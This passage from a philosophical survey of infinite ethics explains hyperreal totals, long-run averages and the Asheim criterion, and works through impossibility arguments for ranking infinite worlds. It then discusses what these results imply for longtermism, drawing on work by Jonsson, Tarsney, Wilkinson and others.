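The conflict with utilitarianism comes from treating rooms as the locations of value, as in the example of the soccer team whose players change positions. If guests are the locations and they only swap rooms, each guest's value is the same in both worlds, so the worlds are equally good. The example of the immortal's days is a better test of natural order, because SBI2 ranks worlds there that Strong Pareto and SBI1 do not.

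### Hyperreal totals

Another approach uses *hyperreal numbers* to give every world a total. These numbers extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones, and obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Ord suggested this approach to Bostrom in 2004, and Marcus Pivato developed it independently in a 2008 working paper.

Each hyperreal can be represented by an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers, and a world's total is the hyperreal represented by its sequence of running totals. A world with 1 everywhere has running totals 1, 2, 3, ..., which represent an infinite number called ω. A world with 2 everywhere has running totals 2, 4, 6, ..., which represent 2ω. If the value at one location in the world of 1s rises to 3, the total becomes ω + 2, so a finite gain at a single location increases an infinite total.

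To compare two hyperreals, we compare their sequences place by place. If one sequence is higher from some point onwards, it represents the larger number. Otherwise we need an *ultrafilter*, which specifies the sets of places that count as "large". Every set that leaves out only finitely many places is large, and whenever we divide the places into two sets, exactly one of them is large. To keep these choices consistent, any set that contains a large set is also large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. One hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence is higher on a large set of places.

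Many ultrafilters meet these conditions, and they can give different totals. The running totals of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so the total is 1 if the odd places form a large set and 0 if the even places do. Bostrom compares the zero world with 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ..., whose running totals are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, .... This world is better than the zero world, worse, or equally good, depending on the ultrafilter. Catching-up leaves the pair unranked because the running totals keep moving above and below 0.

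Ord shows that if we call one world better than another only when its hyperreal total is greater under every ultrafilter, we get exactly the overtaking ranking. This is because the only sets that belong to every ultrafilter are those that leave out finitely many places. If we choose a single ultrafilter instead, we get a complete ranking that agrees with overtaking wherever overtaking ranks two worlds. Lauwers and Vallentyne use ultrafilters in a similar way to build the complete rankings that satisfy their four premises.

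These extra verdicts are arbitrary, and nobody can fully describe the ranking that produces them. Mathematicians use the axiom of choice to prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but the proof does not provide a specific example. Ord cites results by William Zame, Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey showing that any complete ranking of endless streams of welfare depends on the axiom of choice if it satisfies both Strong Pareto and Anonymity for finite rearrangements.

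The totals also depend on order, and Ord says he cannot see how to apply the method to an unordered set of people. Even an ordered set may have no natural starting point. Bostrom considers a line of locations with values ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., the same values as the talents in the infinite soccer team. If we start at the location with value −1 and expand equally in both directions, the running totals are −1, −3, −5, ..., so the total is negative and infinite. If we start at the location with value 1, the running totals are 1, 3, 5, ..., so the total is positive and infinite.

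### Giving up Strong Pareto

Ranking worlds by long-run average welfare can give a complete ranking without an ultrafilter, if we consider only worlds where the average converges. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, defends this approach for comparing welfare across generations. He thinks that completeness and *continuity* both matter in economics. Continuity requires, roughly, that tiny changes in welfare not overturn a ranking. To keep both, he weakens Pareto. Under his version, a world is better if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount, but not necessarily if only some generations gain or if the gains shrink towards zero.

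Ranking worlds by long-run average is a large concession for an additive theorist, because raising one generation from 1 to 3 leaves the average unchanged and so makes the world no better. The world is also no better by this rule if the generations gain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, even though every generation is better off, because the average gain approaches 0. Averages depend on order too. In the rearranged list of the immortal's days, the averages are 2.75 for U and 3 for V, so the ranking reverses.

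Asheim and colleagues give up Pareto to keep full Anonymity, which they call Strong Anonymity. Their method uses each world's *limit inferior*, the lowest level that infinitely many people have or come arbitrarily close to. It lists everyone below this level, from the worst off upwards. If there are only finitely many such people, it fills the rest of the list with the limit inferior itself. It ignores anyone above the limit inferior, because a list that starts with the worst off would never reach them.

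| World | Limit inferior | List used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, ... |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... |

We then compare the lists by Lauwers and Vallentyne's sum-of-differences rule. Under the criterion, we can also transform welfare levels before adding, for example to give more weight to people who are badly off. Rearranging a world does not change its list, so Anonymity holds.

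The method is sensitive to gains below the limit inferior. In the top row of the table, raising the person at 0 to 1/2 makes the world better. Strong Pareto holds in full among worlds where no later person is worse off than an earlier one. This helps explain why the criterion works well in models of economic growth.

Gains above the limit inferior do not affect the ranking. If everyone at 1 in 1, 0, 1, 0, ... rises to 5, the world ranks no higher, although infinitely many people have gained 4 units each. Halving everyone's welfare in the bottom row does not lower that world's ranking, which violates Weak Pareto. The criterion also violates Sum, because it ranks 1, 0, 0, 0, ... as equally good as a world of 0s, though their totals are 1 and 0. This is a serious problem for the utilitarians whom Lauwers and Vallentyne address, who already accept that finite totals should decide which world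 is better.

The ranking is still incomplete, because the gains and losses between two lists can both be infinite. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, questioned whether full Anonymity is appropriate for an endless sequence of generations. He was responding to a related criterion by Zuber and Asheim, and proposed a modified version of it that satisfies Anonymity only for finite rearrangements.

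### Why no impartial rule can rank every pair

Askell argued that no transitive ranking can satisfy Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance and also rank every pair of worlds. Goodman and Lederman restate the argument using only two levels of welfare, 0 and 1. Suppose A and B are infinite groups with no members in common, and Ann belongs to A.

| World | Ann | Rest of A | B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
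| U | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U⁻ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose U is better than V. We can pair each member of A with a member of B and swap the two members of each pair. This turns U into V and V into U. Permutation Invariance then implies that V is better than U, which is a contradiction. The same swap rules out V being better than U. So if the two worlds are comparable, they are equally good.

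But U and V cannot be equally good either. U is better than U⁻ by Strong Pareto, because Ann is better off and nobody is worse off. If V is as good as U, then V is also better than U⁻ by Transitivity. Without Ann, A is still infinite, so we can pair its remaining members with the members of B and swap them. This turns V into U⁻ and U⁻ into V, so Permutation Invariance implies that U⁻ is better than V. This is a contradiction, so the only remaining possibility is that U and V are incomparable.

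The argument uses neither Sum nor Zero Independence, so it does not depend on adding up welfare. An egalitarian who accepts its premises must accept incomparability too. The argument also applies to the pair 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., so any rule that ranks this pair must violate one of the premises. Catching-up ranks the pair and violates Permutation Invariance.

The rules therefore give up different things:

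| Rule | Ranks every pair? | Strong Pareto? | Permutation Invariance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-differences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Catching-up and overtaking | No | Yes | No |
| SBI2, for locations ordered like days | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperreal totals with one ultrafilter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-run average | Only if both averages exist | No | No |
| Asheim and colleagues' criterion | No | No | Yes |

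Giving up Permutation Invariance is reasonable when the locations are the days of one life, since rearranging infinitely many days can change how often the good ones occur. The case is much weaker when the locations are people, because catching-up and hyperreal totals can then rank more worlds only by relying on the order in which the people are listed, and a different order can reverse the ranking.

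## What the rule implies for longtermism

*Longtermism* is, roughly, the view that the value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future. The simplest argument for it is utilitarian. If civilization lasts for millions of years, nearly everyone our acts could affect will live long after us, so a small change in their prospects may matter more than anything we do for the present generation. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) ask in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* whether this argument still works if the future, or the universe as a whole, is infinite.

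### Finite effects in an infinite world

Bostrom describes a problem he calls infinitarian paralysis. Suppose the world already contains infinite amounts of positive and negative value, and each of our acts can add or remove only a finite amount. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged, so a utilitarian who compares totals has to conclude that no act, not even saving a million lives, makes the world better or worse.

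The sum-of-differences rule avoids this result. In an example from Tarsney and Wilkinson, only three people fare differently in two infinite worlds:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| U − V | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ... |

Both totals are infinite, but the gains come to 2 and the losses to 1, so U is better. Everyone from the fourth person onwards does not affect the comparison, whatever their welfare.

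Lauwers and Vallentyne's rule compares only worlds that contain the same locations. They call the ranking of worlds with different locations "a tricky business" and set it aside. Longtermists can't do that, because acts that shape the far future change who lives in it. Preventing extinction adds people, and even a policy that doesn't change the size of the population affects when couples meet and conceive, so different children are born. Derek Parfit made this *non-identity effect* famous, and Jonsson cites Hilary Greaves's argument that even helping someone across the street may eventually change who exists.

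### Counting absent people as 0

A simple extension of the rule gives people a value of 0 in any world where they don't exist, then adds up the differences as before. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, say that Lauwers and Vallentyne suggested it, but the 2004 paper does not state it. That paper's main remark about differing locations is an objection to Isomorphism: if one infinite world contains everyone in another plus further people, and everyone in both has a value of 1, an additive theorist should not call the two worlds equally good. The extension fits that remark, and it agrees with Sum when both worlds have finite totals. Jonsson finds a rule of this kind in a 2014 paper by Frank Arntzenius.

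This extension lets longtermists count extra lives in an infinite world. Suppose that preventing a disaster lowers the present generation's total welfare by a million units and adds a billion people with 5 units each. If nobody else's welfare changes, the world is better by 4.999 billion units.

Unlike the original rule, the extension depends on where we set the zero point, because a person missing from a world always counts as 0 there. Adding a life at level 5 counts as a gain of 5, but if we set the zero point 6 units higher, adding the same life counts as a loss of 1. So anyone who adopts the extension needs a view about which lives are worth adding. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the same method works for critical-level theories, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some fixed level.

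### Conservation and depletion

The extension still fails in a case that matters to longtermists. Jonsson adapts it from Parfit. A society can conserve a natural resource or deplete it. Depletion makes life slightly better for a while and then worse for ever. For simplicity, one person lives in each period of eighty years:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ... |
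| Depletion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| Difference | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |

If the same people would exist under both policies, the sum-of-differences rule ranks conservation higher, because its losses total 2 and its gains are infinite. The order of the periods doesn't affect this result.

Now suppose that the two policies lead to entirely different people. If we count absent people as 0, the comparison looks like this:

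| People | Conservation | Depletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many who exist only under conservation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two who exist only under depletion | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Infinitely many others who exist only under depletion | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The gains and losses are now both infinite, so the rule gives no verdict. Jonsson thinks few writers on infinite ethics have noticed how badly theories based on people handle this case.

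Saying that a world is better whenever its people have higher welfare would not help. Jonsson compares a future with a billion people in each generation, all at welfare level 2, to one with ten people in each generation, all at 2.1. Individual welfare is higher in the smaller population, but a total utilitarian has little reason to prefer it.

His own solution is to match people by when they are born. The location of value is then "the person born at time *t*", whoever that is. The person born in period 3 has 2 under conservation and 1 under depletion, and so on for every later period. This restores the differences in the first table, so conservation again ranks higher.

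Jonsson bases the matching on Parfit's *No Difference View*. Suppose we think a policy will affect the welfare of certain future people, and then discover that it will also change who those people are. On Parfit's view, this discovery should not alter our moral judgment. If policies did not change identities, the person born in period 3 would be the same under either policy, so Jonsson treats the two possible people as one location. He adds that we can affect distant generations only through their living conditions, and that we already think about "the people living in year *t*" without having particular individuals in mind.

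This approach also avoids Cain's conflict between people and times, because it counts whole lives. Since births come in order, it lets us use rules such as catching-up. Jonsson considers two futures with different people, one with welfare 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, ... and the other with 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, .... If we match the people by birth order, the futures form a double infinity pair, but the first future's running total is always higher.

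The rule conflicts with Pareto over people. Jonsson illustrates the conflict with Askell's example of a freezer that contains infinitely many fertilized eggs. We can incubate the eggs in any order on an island with room for one person at a time. Each egg becomes the same person no matter when we incubate it. Conditions on the island give its occupant a wellbeing of either 2 or 1.

Suppose conditions are good in every second period and we incubate the eggs in numerical order, so the even-numbered people have 2 and the odd-numbered people have 1. If conditions were instead good only in every fourth period, there would still be infinitely many good periods, and we could give them to all the even-numbered people and to person 1. Person 1 would be better off and nobody would be worse off, so this would be an improvement according to Pareto over people. But if we match people by birth, the change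 is for the worse, because periods 2, 6, 10 and so on go from 2 to 1 and no period improves.

Jonsson replies that Pareto over people has a strange implication of its own. If we keep the good conditions in every second period and change only the order of the eggs, we can again make person 1 better off without harming anyone. Pareto over people counts this as an improvement, though living conditions are the same. Jonsson thinks the order should not matter.

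That reply is unlikely to persuade someone who values welfare because it is good for people, since person 1 has a better life. In effect, Jonsson treats people as Lauwers and Vallentyne treat soccer players, as occupants of the positions that carry the value. The approach is also hard to apply outside simple models. If two policies lead to generations of different sizes, there is no obvious way to match their members, and Jonsson leaves such cases for later work.

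Askell accepts people as the basic locations and concludes that many infinite worlds cannot be ranked against each other. Jonsson reports that her arguments imply this for most pairs. If the future is endless and almost any act eventually changes who is born, even ordinary acts could have outcomes that cannot be ranked. Utilitarians would then face a different kind of paralysis, in which there is often no fact about which option is better, though the options are not equally good.

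### Choosing under uncertainty

We rarely know which outcome an act will have, so Bostrom's complaint about mere rankings matters here. We also need to know how much better one world is than another. The sum-of-differences rule provides this information when the gains and losses are both finite. If an act has an even chance of making the world better by 10 or worse by 4, we can weight these differences by their probabilities and get an expected improvement of 3. This weighting requires an extra principle, since the rule itself covers only outcomes.

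Tarsney and Wilkinson propose a principle of this kind. For each person and each level of welfare, we find how much an option changes the probability that the person has that level, and multiply the change by the level. We then add the results for all people and levels. The principle gives a verdict only if the order of addition makes no difference. In their example, a fair coin determines the outcome of two options:

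| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| P, tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Q, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three people have expected welfare of 2, 1 and 0 under P, and 1, 0 and 1 under Q. Everyone else has an even chance of 1 or 0 under both, so P is better by 1. P would still be better by 1 if everyone else got 1 on heads and 0 on tails under P, and the reverse under Q. The choice would then affect what happens to infinitely many people without changing their chances.

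Tarsney and Wilkinson make a small change to the principle so that it can rank more cases: they allow welfare to be measured from a baseline other than 0. Suppose that infinitely many possible people each have a 5% chance of a life at level 2, a 5% chance of a life at level 1, and a 90% chance of not existing. Raising the chance of level 2 to 5.1% and lowering the chance of level 1 to 4.9% is clearly an improvement, but the original principle can't rank the change, because the increases and decreases both produce infinite sums. With a baseline of 1, each person gains 0.001 and there are no losses.

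The adjusted principle can also help with the depletion case. Suppose that every possible person from period 3 onwards is exactly as likely to exist under one policy as under the other. Those who exist have lives at level 2 under conservation, instead of level 1 under depletion. With a baseline of 1 for these people, conservation has infinite expected gains and only a finite expected loss from the first two periods. So the problem arises when we know who will exist under each policy, or when the probabilities differ, and not simply because the policies lead to different people.

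The rule leaves some choices unranked even though they look easy. Suppose we can either give infinitely many people 2 each for certain, or take a gamble that gives them all 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. The gamble makes the world infinitely better if it succeeds and infinitely worse if it fails. Multiplying these infinite differences by their probabilities doesn't show which matters more, even if *p* is 0.99, and changing the baseline doesn't help.

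We could compare the two options by calculating each person's expected welfare under each, then adding up the differences. The gamble gives each person 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, which is more than 2 if *p* is above 1/2. The two options are equally good if *p* is exactly 1/2. This method implies *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone higher expected welfare.

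But ex ante Pareto can conflict with Sum. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) gives an example, which we can describe as a process that reaches groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... people in turn. After each group, the process has a 1/3 chance of stopping. When it stops, everyone in the last group reached has welfare −1, everyone in earlier groups has 1, and everyone in later groups has 0. People whose group is reached have a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of −1, so everyone's expected welfare is positive. Yet the last group always has one more member than all the earlier groups together, so the total is certain to be −1.

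If we reverse all the signs, everyone's expected welfare is negative and the total is certain to be 1. Ex ante Pareto ranks the original lottery above the reversed one, although every possible outcome of the original is worse by Sum. An additive theorist could restrict ex ante Pareto to cases where it does not conflict with comparisons between outcomes. That would be enough to rank the gamble against 2 for certain, but the restriction would need its own justification.

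### A lottery argument against incomparability

Tarsney and colleagues also use lotteries to argue that no two outcomes are incomparable. They rely on two principles:

- *Negative Dominance*: one lottery is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other.
- *Personal Good*: if everyone has the same probability of existing in two lotteries, and one lottery gives some people better chances and everyone else equally good chances, that lottery is better.

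"Better chances" here means that, for every level of welfare, the person is at least as likely to reach or exceed it, and for at least one level, more likely. People with very different attitudes to risk can accept this definition.

To apply the argument to infinite worlds, let A be the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and B the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Let A⁺ be the same as A except that one person with 1 has 2 instead. Two infinite groups, S and T, face one of these lotteries:

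| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | S has A, T has B | S has B, T has A |
| Alike | S has A⁺, T has A | S has B, T has B |

Under either lottery, each person has an even chance of their place in pattern A or pattern B, except the person who might have 2, whose chances are better under Alike. So by Personal Good, Alike is better. But each outcome of Alike forms a double infinity pair with each outcome of Opposite. If such pairs are incomparable, as Lauwers and Vallentyne believe, Negative Dominance implies that Alike is not better.

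Someone who accepts both lottery principles must therefore deny that A and B are incomparable. They must then also give up Transitivity, Strong Pareto or Permutation Invariance, because no ranking that compares A with B satisfies all three.

Tarsney and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the value of outcomes seems more basic than the value of lotteries, so it would be odd for principles about lotteries to determine which outcomes are comparable. Another is that Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict in their own example of the growing groups even if every outcome is comparable, so at least one of the two principles is not true in general. This considerably weakens the argument in infinite cases, where Lauwers and Vallentyne need incomparability most.

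Some reasons to reject Personal Good have nothing to do with incomparability. Egalitarians may prefer a lottery that guarantees equality to one that gives everyone slightly better chances but always leaves one person worse off than the rest. One might also doubt that a chance is good for a person, since nobody benefits from how their life might have gone.

Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability would do better to reject Negative Dominance, especially if they interpret incomparability as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. Suppose that A is better than B on some of these rankings and worse on others. On average, each lottery gives the two groups one A and one B, and Alike adds a chance of an extra unit. A ranking that weighs outcomes by probability can then favour Alike whether it places A or B higher. But several prominent defenders of incomparability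 accept Negative Dominance or something stronger.

### When acts have predictable infinite effects

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that the usual argument for longtermism survives for acts with finite effects, since we can ignore everyone whose prospects are the same whatever we do. They think our actual situation is close to this finite case, because the effects of our acts can't travel faster than light and the universe will probably reach a state in which life as we know it is impossible.

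Even after that, random fluctuations might keep producing conscious minds forever. Our acts could affect which minds appear, but we have no evidence about how. If each possible mind has the same probability of appearing whatever we do, these effects don't change how our acts compare. The probabilities have to match exactly, though, because tiny differences for infinitely many people can add up to infinite gains and losses.

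Tarsney and Wilkinson also consider unlikely but possible ways we could predictably affect infinitely many people. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time and so simulate infinitely many minds. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive would then make these populations more likely to exist.

Some choices of this kind are easy to rank. If an act raises the probability of an infinite population, all with welfare 1, from 50% to 51%, the expected gain is infinite. No finite loss of welfare can outweigh it, which strengthens the case for longtermism. But this is also troubling, because even a tiny probability of such a population would take priority over any finite benefit to people alive now.

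Other choices are much harder. The infinite population might contain infinitely many people at welfare level 1 and infinitely many at −1. Or our choices might affect whether its welfare levels follow the pattern 2, 6, 2, 6, ... or 3, 4, 3, 4, ..., for example by changing how much future societies value equality. Neither Tarsney and Wilkinson's original principle nor the version with a baseline ranks the options in these cases. If people have no natural order, Lauwers and Vallentyne's view implies that the two patterns are incomparable, because infinitely many people are better off by 2 under the first pattern and infinitely many are worse off by 1.

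Tarsney and Wilkinson therefore think that infinite effects will either leave the case for longtermism at least as strong as before or undermine it through widespread incomparability. Which they do depends partly on how we match people across outcomes and on whether a theory may consider where and when people live. Tarsney and Wilkinson would see widespread incomparability as a good reason to abandon the underlying utilitarian theory. They consider discounting future welfare, giving priority to those close to us, counting only people who will exist whatever we do, and ignoring very small probabilities. All of these would weaken the case for longtermism, but they find each less plausible than trying to extend utilitarianism to infinite worlds.
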